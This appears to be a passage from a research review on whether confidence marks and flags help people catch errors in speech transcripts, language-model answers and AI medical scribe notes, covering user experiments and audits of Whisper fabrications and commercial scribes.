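In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues had nine people, from skilled transcribers to crowd workers, correct automatic transcripts of four TED talks. The transcribers could click on a segment to hear it. In one version they edited plain text. In another they also saw a second copy of the transcript, which appeared in time with the audio. Its words ranged in colour from black for high confidence to red for low confidence.

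The average word error rate was 17.6% before correction, 13.1% after plain editing and 13.4% after editing with the coloured copy. The two kinds of editing did not differ significantly, and the colours had almost no effect on speed. Marks on single words therefore did not help, even with replay. Transcribers missed more errors in segments that contained more errors, with or without the colours.

The researchers had already used confidence to choose what the transcribers worked on, though, which may have left little for the colours to add. They had selected only segments of up to 15 words that consisted mostly of low-confidence words. These segments had a word error rate of 21.2%, compared with 2.5% for the rest. They contained 53% of the words and, by these figures, about 90% of the errors.

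Marking whole segments can therefore cover far more than half of the errors, which is hard to do by marking single words, but someone then has to check about half of the transcript. For the hardest segments, where more than 20% to 30% of words were wrong, Sperber and colleagues got better results by having people retype every word below the coloured text. Retyping may stop a reader from skimming over a plausible error, but it took about twice as long as editing.

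Earlier studies also tested whether marking likely errors speeds up correction. In *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001) had fifteen people dictate newspaper sentences and correct them by voice and pen. One version highlighted likely errors and had a button that jumped to the next one. People corrected 4.1 words per minute with this help and 4.8 without it. The difference was not significant, and there was no sign that highlighting saved time.

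The highlighting correctly classified 89% of words as right or wrong. That accuracy was useful because this recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong, so marking nothing would have been correct for only 75%. In the 2008 experiment, marking nothing would have been correct for 91.5%. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that marks become less useful as errors become more common, because so much text is highlighted that people read all of it carefully anyway. They also point out that the times in the 2001 study include making corrections, so a small change in the time needed to find errors could have gone unnoticed.

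Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, tried a similar combination of highlighted words and a command that jumps to the next suspect word. They were more optimistic, concluding from what they call simple experiments that these functions "can be valuable".

Researchers disagree about what a study of voicemail transcripts shows. Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) compared two ways of editing the transcripts, choosing from a menu of suggestions and plain typing. Kuhn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that highlighting slightly improves accuracy. But Vertanen and Kristensson say that Burke and colleagues never compared text with and without confidence shading, and that the shading was meant to let readers skip doubtful words. If they are right, the study can't show whether marking doubtful words helps people find errors.

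### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

People who can't hear the speaker depend on the text much more than an editor who can listen to the recording. In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) showed deaf and hard-of-hearing people videos of simulated business meetings with automatic captions that got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. A pilot with 21 people compared twelve ways of showing confidence. A study with 107 people then compared plain captions with captions that marked uncertain words in italics, underlining, or bold yellow text.

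Participants liked the idea of marks but preferred the plain captions once they had used both. Their most common complaint was that the marks were distracting, since they already had to divide their attention between the captions and the other person. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same. This impression could be useful if readers had been trusting the captions too much, or harmful if it made them doubt correct words. The study measured preferences rather than understanding, so it can't show which.

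*Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes interviews with eight students at a school for the deaf about captions in augmented-reality glasses. One student wanted to know which words were doubtful so as to lip-read at those moments instead of reading. Most of the students suggested a small icon next to the word, and their favourite was an angry face. Such a mark would direct readers to evidence outside the captions, the speaker's lips, while they could still see it. Someone reading the transcript a day later would have no similar evidence to check.

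### Signalling doubt in spoken output

Some people hear a speech recogniser's result instead of reading it, for example because they are blind or using a smart speaker. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) asked 48 sighted people to record themselves reading short sentences, which Google's recogniser transcribed and a synthetic voice read back. Participants then said whether the result matched the original sentence, which was still on the screen.

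The software gave each sentence a single confidence score. If the score was below 0.93, the software either slowed the voice or played a beep before the sentence. In a pilot, this threshold caught 85% of the sentences with an error and wrongly flagged 25% of the correct ones.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Total time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
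| Slow if confidence is low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep if confidence is low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences worked significantly better than slowing every sentence. But its 5-point gain over normal playback, the more important comparison, was not significant (p = .1). The beep gave listeners the same information as selective slowing and produced no gain over normal playback. Combining a warning with a better chance to hear the words may help.

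Participants had the correct sentence in front of them, and after reporting a mismatch they could mark which words were wrong or missing and where the voice had added something. Across all four kinds of playback, they located 62% of missing words and 49% of substituted words, but only 2% of inserted words. The result for insertions is the most relevant to fabrications, because insertions are the ordinary error type closest to a fabricated span.

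That figure probably exaggerates the problem. To report an insertion, a participant had to press a small plus button between two words, which is less obvious than pressing a word that sounded wrong. Most insertions in such short sentences were probably also short. In the paper's example, the recogniser turned "I do recommend your book" into "I really do command your book group", and a listener could easily miss "really". Someone who had just spoken the original would be much more likely to notice an invented sentence about a mixing bowl.

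### Checkers who do not know what was said

In almost all of these experiments, people had either just read the text aloud, as in the dictation studies, or heard the recording, as in the editing studies. Many real checkers have done neither. A lawyer who reads a transcript without the audio has to judge the words by whether they make sense, and a fluent fabrication usually does. Marks could be more useful to such a reader than they were in these experiments, because the reader would catch so little unaided, or less useful, because the reader has no way to check a marked phrase.

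None of the correction experiments reports separately how many fluent fabrications people caught. The older recognisers chose among words matched to the sound, so they probably produced few multi-word fabrications. Whisper does produce them, but Kuhn and colleagues counted all errors together. The results therefore show how marks affect the correction of ordinary errors, and any conclusion about fabrications has to be inferred from them.

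Access to the recording isn't a complete safeguard either. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined transcripts that a version of Whisper produced from clear recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Of the words and phrases it substituted, 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the original. In one transcript, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

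Reading a transcript can also change what a listener hears, an effect called priming. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's output, and despite their phonetic training they missed several errors in the early rounds. In a pilot study they describe, people reviewed unmarked transcripts of clear audio, and fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. A mark might counter priming by prompting the listener to doubt a particular word, but only if the recogniser gave that word a low score.

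Replaying the recording doesn't always show whether the transcript is correct. Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not make out even after repeated listening. The recogniser had written words for 57 of them and omitted the other 12 without marking a gap. A checker who replays one of the 57 can neither confirm nor reject the text, and may well accept it because it is already on the page. The most useful mark there would label the speech as unintelligible rather than prompt a correction.

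No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether marking fabricated words helps people correct them. Researchers could give people transcripts with known fabrications, with and without marks, and let only half the participants hear the recording. They could use the clips in which Barański and colleagues had annotators mark the exact invented words. They would need to count both the marked fabrications people caught and the unmarked ones they accepted. The nearest existing evidence comes from people reading marked answers by language models, since these readers often do not know the right answer beforehand.

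## Experiments with people reading marked AI answers

People who ask a language model a question have to judge the answer by its text, any marks on it, and any sources they open. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marks help these readers and whether it matters how much text each mark covers.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

The researchers recruited 192 adults in the United States, most with a university degree and none in a medical job. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that are hard to settle with a quick search, such as whether US regulators have approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Each question came with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links under an answer or search the web in a panel on the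 same screen.

A quarter of the participants saw the answers without marks, and the rest saw one of three displays. The word-level display shaded words in red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. It averaged the log probabilities of a word's pieces, so the invented "Hathaway" would have had an uncertainty of 0.47. The step-level display broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, in a diagram of linked boxes. GPT-4o mini had stated an uncertainty percentage for each box. The answer-level display used a bar to show one stated uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.

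| Display | Agreement with AI | Agreement when AI was right | Agreement when AI was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often, and accuracy did not improve with any display. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy depends only on the gap between agreement with right answers, $a_R$, and agreement with wrong ones, $a_W$:

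$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12 a_R+\tfrac12(1-a_W)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a_R-a_W)$$

Word-level marks raised $a_R$ by 5.9 percentage points and $a_W$ by 5.6, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

The interaction between display and correctness was not significant, so there is no good evidence that the marks affected agreement differently for right and wrong answers. Overreliance may still have changed. The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw averages, agreement with wrong answers rose more than in those estimates, from 47.2% without marks to 58.3% with word-level marks.

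With the step-level display, people clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to report relying on the AI's answer. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper gives rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which do not fit an overall rate of 31.8%, but all three rates are well below 55.7%.

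The step-level and answer-level displays also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, while the word-level display made no significant difference to it.

The rise in agreement with word-level marks needs replication. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on ten measures. Of those 30 comparisons, one or two would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They chose the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in agreement from 67% to 80%, so the study could easily have missed an improvement in accuracy of a few points.

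### Different methods behind each display

The three displays differed in the source of their scores and in their appearance, as well as in granularity (how finely the uncertainty is divided), whose effect the experiment is supposed to show. The word scores were token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model generated as text. One display shaded the text, another turned it into a diagram, and the third added a bar.

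Villavicencio and colleagues say these differences reflect real-world constraints, because each level of detail has its own scoring methods and needs its own display. They argue that a uniform design would have been unrealistic and forced some groups to use a poor display. They kept the answer text the same and checked that the scores in the different displays did not obviously conflict.

This defence is reasonable if the aim is to compare three kinds of product, but it does not justify attributing the results to granularity. One participant who saw the diagram did no checking because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". A diagram without uncertainty scores might have had the same effect, but no group in the experiment saw one. It also would not have been difficult to vary granularity alone, for example by averaging the word scores over each sentence and shading whole sentences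 in the same red.

### Doubt in the first person

An earlier experiment with medical questions from the same collection had a more encouraging result. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. Half of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

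First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt had weaker, non-significant effects in the same direction, with an accuracy of 67.9%. People without AI were most accurate, at 74.2%, since the AI was wrong half the time. The doubt therefore at best undid the damage from the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to the AI's answers at random, so the doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong. It could still help because people accepted too many wrong answers without it. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0% of people who saw no expressions of doubt answered correctly, compared with 64.7% of people without AI. When people accept wrong answers this often, almost anything that makes them more cautious will improve accuracy.

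The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Within the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy on wrong AI answers by 8.4 points (43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it on right ones by 3.0 (92.2% to 89.2%). If a share $w$ of the AI's answers are wrong, the overall change from adding doubt to an answer is

$$\Delta=8.4\,w-3.0\,(1-w)$$

This is zero at $w\approx0.26$. For impersonal doubt, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the break-even share is about 0.43. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis. If a system were wrong only 5% of the time, first-person doubt placed at random would reduce accuracy by about 2.4 points, assuming people reacted in the same way. In a system with few errors, doubt therefore helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. That is hard to achieve using models' stated confidence, which is often far too high.

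People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt. Impersonal doubt did not have this effect.

### Highlights that predict edits

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlight. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code: one without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a generation probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. The two kinds of highlight looked the same and covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks.

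The edit highlights marked tokens that at least four of six programmers had changed when correcting the same code earlier. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to the end of every result. The edit highlights covered only that "0", while the probability highlights covered correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". Like names in a long answer, the first word of a line can have a low probability even when it is correct.

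| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. They were only marginally faster with edit highlights than with no highlights (p = .066), but the time limit probably reduced the measured difference, since it stopped 70% of people in the other two conditions and 44% with edit highlights. The differences in tests passed were large but not significant, which is unsurprising with 30 people.

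Edit highlights also led people to change more of the highlighted code. People left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them. Highlighting low-probability tokens made hardly any difference, as people left 76.8% of them unchanged without highlights and 73.9% with them.

The edit highlights came from people who had already solved the same three problems, so they were close to an answer key. They show how much good highlights could help, but not that a system can produce them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on records of users' edits. They acknowledge that such a model would not mark mistakes that people consistently overlook, and fluent fabrications may well be among these.

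### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An answer can also contain signals that no software has marked, such as an explanation or a list of sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions and varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it listed sources. Participants could open the sources but could not search the web. The researchers chose questions that people in a pilot study got wrong more often than not, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

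| The answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as word-level marks did in the medical experiment. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a useful flag should do. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a model that invents its references would not give readers the same benefit.

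Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% if it did not. The researchers did not control which explanations had contradictions, so the three questions involved could partly explain the difference. A contradiction, unlike a probability, gives readers a reason for doubt that they can check themselves. The researchers recommend highlighting contradictions but did not test this.

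### Reliance across languages

When readers have little else to go on, the wording of an answer strongly affects whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

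Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether such phrases work the same way outside English. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person was given 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI answer and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

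The researchers combined the results with a separate test of how often models are wrong when they use confident wording. They multiplied the two rates:

$$\text{overreliance risk}=P(\text{person relies}\mid\text{confident wording})\times P(\text{answer wrong}\mid\text{confident wording})$$

| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong despite confident wording | Overreliance risk |
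|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

About 4% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in English were weak ones such as "I think", compared with 59% in Japanese. But the same bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and so conveys less doubt. A developer who has tested a warning phrase only in English therefore can't assume that its translation will work as well.

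The risk figures are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. Participants in the experiment couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones because they never saw them. In ordinary use, people would see the whole answer and might notice that some of it looked wrong.

### Poor flags

The results may be mixed because the flags were often in the wrong places. The code experiment supports this most directly, because the researchers changed the signal used to place the highlights and kept the display the same. Highlights based on token probability had no measurable effect, while highlights on tokens likely to be edited saved time and directed people to the right tokens. Word-level shading in the medical experiment also used token probabilities, so it may have failed for the same reason.

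Poor flags do not explain the answer-level results in that experiment. One wrong answer, with a stated uncertainty of 87%, included the false claim that the drug dupilumab was approved for chronic rhinosinusitis before asthma, and a made-up rationale that regulators put the more pressing need first. The other wrong answers had uncertainties of 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. In 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty.

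These flags were therefore good, at least on these questions, but people who saw them agreed with wrong answers no less often. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have judged five of these seven correctly (71%), while the participants' accuracy over all eight questions was 61.7%.

Participants had no way of knowing that the percentages deserved this much attention. Some complained that the displays did not explain how the model arrived at its scores, and others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. Even an accurate flag helps only people who have reason to believe it. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, expressions of doubt added at random improved accuracy, so inaccurate flags can also help if the AI is wrong often enough.

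### Unmarked text read as verified

Readers might also assume that unmarked text has been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual spans, warns that a partly highlighted answer encourages this assumption. The risk is greatest for a fabrication that a model repeats in every sample. The paper recommends that interfaces make clear that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness.

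Some readers reason this way. One programmer in the code experiment said of code without a highlight, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine". A participant in the 2024 medical experiment reported assuming that the AI was usually correct if it seemed confident. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain answers with no statement of confidence than on confidently worded ones.

The behavioural evidence is weaker than these remarks suggest. In the code experiment, 87.1% of the tokens without a highlight survived when edit highlights were present, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. This looks like neglect of unmarked code, but the second figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit highlights would have covered. The paper's other rates imply that those made up about 23% of the tokens. Leaving them out gives

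$$\frac{79.3-0.23\times53.5}{0.77}\approx87$$

so people kept about 87% of the unmarked tokens either way.

The 2024 medical experiment points in the opposite direction. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, participants who saw first-person doubt on other answers were accurate 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for those who saw impersonal doubt and 33.0% for those who never saw any. If people read unmarked answers as verified, both groups that saw doubt should have been less accurate than the group that did not. Seeing doubt on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them. However, the figures come from separately fitted models and the researchers did not test the difference, so it could be chance.

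In the dictation experiment, by contrast, people appeared to find fewer errors in the words without visible underlining. The type of mark may explain the difference. A mark on one word in a sentence suggests that the system has assessed the other words and found them sound, whereas readers can infer little about one answer from doubt about the previous one. Data from the word-level group in the medical experiment could test this explanation, but Villavicencio and colleagues do not report whether the false claims that people accepted were shaded. They suggest that the shading reassured people locally, which fits the rise in agreement but remains untested.

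### Flags in place of independent checks

The step-level display is the clearest case of people relying on flags instead of checking answers themselves. People who saw it opened fewer links and made fewer searches. Among participants who said why they had not verified answers, twelve had seen step-level marks, five had seen answer-level marks and four had seen word-level marks. Villavicencio and colleagues propose that people used the step-level diagram as a kind of internal verification.

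This change did not make them accept more wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was 51.9% with the diagram and 51.7% without marks. Agreement did rise in the word-level group, but that group did not check significantly less. The replacement of checks therefore explains why link clicks fell, but not why agreement rose.

Part of the reason may be that checking sources helped less than one would hope. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. People chose when to open sources, so the true effect of opening one could be smaller or larger. Even those who opened a source agreed with the wrong answer in most cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

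In the medical experiment, the AI wrongly called spironolactone an approved treatment for acne, but one of the links under its answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means outside the approved uses, so a reader who knew the term could have spotted the error without opening the link.

Flags can also prompt readers to check answers. When flags expressed doubt in the first person, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of marked answers and 23.0% of unmarked ones. A statement of doubt gives readers a reason to look elsewhere but nothing more to read, whereas the diagram gave them structured arguments that could feel like enough. This difference in content seems a more likely cause than the level of detail.

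### A design to separate the explanations

None of these experiments independently varied the quality of the flags, what the absence of a flag means, and access to outside evidence, but a single experiment could. Participants would read answers several paragraphs long and identify each statement they did not accept. The researchers would know where every error was. All groups would see the same text, with any flags shown in the same shading.

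Some groups would see no marks, some would see accurate marks on most, but not all, of the errors, and others would see the same number of marks in random places. Half of the groups with marks would also see a notice that nobody had checked the unmarked text. Half of all participants would have links and a search panel, and the rest would have only the answer. The main outcome would be how many unmarked errors people accepted, compared with how many of the same errors the groups without marks accepted.

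| Cause of the extra errors accepted | Accurate instead of random marks | Notice about unmarked text | No access to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor flags | Extra errors disappear | Little change | Little change |
| Unmarked text read as verified | Extra errors remain | Fewer extra errors | Extra errors remain |
| Flags replace independent checks | Extra errors remain | Possibly fewer | Extra errors disappear |

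The explanations could all be partly true, and the results would then show how much each contributes. Accurate marks might even make people trust unmarked text more, because the marks they checked were right.

The errors should include real fabrications that a model gave high probability, since these may be more convincing than mistakes researchers insert by hand. The share of false statements should vary, perhaps between 5% and 50%, because a warning that helps when half of the statements are false may do harm when few are.

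Researchers would also need to record how people read. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied most on the chatbot often went back to its answers as they worked. Time spent on an answer is therefore a poor measure of checking, and researchers would have to log rereading the answer separately from opening a source.

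Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of unmarked errors that people catch, with the usual 80% chance of success, each of the two groups compared would need about 385 independent judgements. Judgements by the same person are not independent. With four per person and a correlation of 0.2, the value that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed in their planning, the requirement is about

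$$\frac{385\times(1+3\times0.2)}{4}\approx154$$

people per group, more than three times the 48 in each of theirs. Testing whether the effect of marks depends on access to sources would take more people still.

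## Audits of transcription and note-writing tools in use

Researchers running an experiment decide which errors people see and how the software marks them, but in everyday use both depend on the product. Audits show how many errors these products leave for a clinician or other checker to find, and a few sources give some idea of what happens to those errors afterward.

### Whisper in 2023 and since

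The bread and peanut butter transcript came from an early large audit. Koenecke and colleagues split nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments and ran them through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. They found fabrications in 187 segments (1.4%), affecting 312 transcripts across the two runs.

They classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% implied a false authority, for example by adding a website link. One speaker described a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

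Fabrications appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Silence and non-vocal sound made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% of the audio from the comparison group. In the researchers' statistical model, that difference alone would raise the odds of a fabrication by about 28%. The actual odds were about 42% higher, so silence and non-vocal sound seem to explain only part of the gap.

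When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced fabrications. Chance can't explain the drop, because 125 of the 187 had produced fabrications in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute it to a November 2023 update to Whisper. Nine of the 12 remaining segments came from people with aphasia.

They also found no comparable fabrications when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the other services, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed. Other recognisers fabricate too, as the *HALAS* clips showed, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* reports a rate of 29.3% for Funasr-ASR on noise recordings. The 1.4% figure describes how one product performed in early 2023 on one kind of interview.

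### From speech to a clinical note

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Typically, a speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan.

The language model that writes the note can hide an error made by the speech recogniser. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking clinic that used a scribe from Epic, a medical records software company. The scribe wrote the heart drug nebivolol as "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). The recogniser may have picked up only the final "lol", Dutch for "fun", and the language model may then have built an ordinary clinical phrase around it.

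The second stage can also lose the recogniser's confidence scores. Suppose a doctor prescribes fifty milligrams of a drug, and the recogniser writes "fifteen" with a confidence of 0.55. If the language model receives only the words, it will write "15 mg" in the note and might give that dose a probability of 0.99. The high probability is reasonable given the transcript, but nothing in the note shows that the dose was doubtful.

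To keep the warning, the software would have to record the set $W$ of transcript words behind each statement in the note. It could then combine the two stages with a rule such as

$$c_{\text{note}}=q\cdot\min_{w\in W}c_w$$

where $c_w$ is the recogniser's confidence in a word and $q$ is the probability that the language model used the words correctly. For the wrong dose this gives $0.99\times0.55\approx0.54$, low enough to trigger a flag. Finding the right words is harder than it sounds. "No known allergies" might depend on a question and a single "no" several lines later. A wholly invented statement has no source words, which could itself be a reason to flag it.

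No published evaluation seems to describe an AI scribe that shows the transcription confidence for each word in the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* explains how Microsoft's DAX Copilot works at Stanford Health Care. Within minutes of a recording ending, the software fills in four sections of the note: history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. Another section documents that the clinician told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text. The paper does not mention confidence marks or links to the recording.

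Some vendors advertise links to the source, such as an Abridge feature that lets a clinician select part of a note and see the matching part of the transcript. This makes a passage easier to check but doesn't show which passages need checking.

### Three scribes, 142 consultations

In the most detailed audit of scribes, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recorded UK primary-care appointments with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios written by the researchers.

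Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, and were told to reject it for any defensible reason. A third model settled disagreements.

The reviewers upheld 618 findings, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) had at least one. The findings represent about 265 distinct errors, since several searches could find the same error.

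Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet Scribe C's note had an examination section describing the rash. The researchers found about 13 distinct errors of this kind in ten consultations. They give no rate because they do not know how many of the other consultations were remote.

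A flag based on the recogniser's confidence would probably miss such errors. The patient's description of a symptom may be clear on the recording, so its words would score highly. The mistake comes later, when the language model turns what the patient said into something the doctor observed. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded the splint as fitted, again using words that had been spoken in the consultation.

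The researchers gave Scribe A transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes had at least one upheld error. Speech-recognition confidence scores could not have flagged any of these errors, because Scribe A had no speech to recognise. The rates for Scribes B and C, which received audio, were 40.4% and 42.3%, but the products differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to speech recognition.

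Recogniser confidence might help most where the recording is unclear. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so the invented allergy could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A recogniser would probably have low confidence in its output at those moments, so the scribe could leave the name or allergy blank and mark it as unheard.

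Fox and colleagues conclude that the products fill such gaps with invented details instead of flagging them. However, they did not count how often a product did flag a gap, so their conclusion describes the errors they found, not how often the products fail to flag gaps.

The products had no patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied the patient's name and sex. They also converted words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates, which a working scribe may legitimately do. Without the findings about invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

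### How the instruction changed the count

The researchers also tested how much the result depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. They had the stricter of the two models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, using the same evidence and settings. This time, they told it to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

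| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction reversed 902 decisions, all from rejected to upheld. For example, the full panel upheld only 4.3% of cases where text was under the wrong heading, because a reviewer told to reject where possible can argue that the information is still in the note. The model upheld 88.5% of these cases under the second instruction, which asked whether the note needs correcting, because a reviewer will usually agree that it does.

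The choice of standard affects measurements of flagging tools as well as scribes. If a checking tool had flagged all 1,295 possible errors, its precision would have been 10% by the panel's standard and 79% by the lenient one, and a vendor could have truthfully published either figure.

Identifying fabrications depends less on the standard applied than identifying many other errors, because a reviewer can search the transcript for the suspect statement. In the full audit, the panel upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications and 6.1% of possible omissions. It upheld 4.5% of cases where the note allegedly recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite, since reviewers can disagree about how firm a statement was.

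Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 findings the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real errors. The panel may well have been too strict, or, as the researchers acknowledge, clinicians may tend to accept whatever a checking system flags. The samples can't show which explanation is right.

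The audit also has no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's own comparison, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

### Rates from vendors and public buyers

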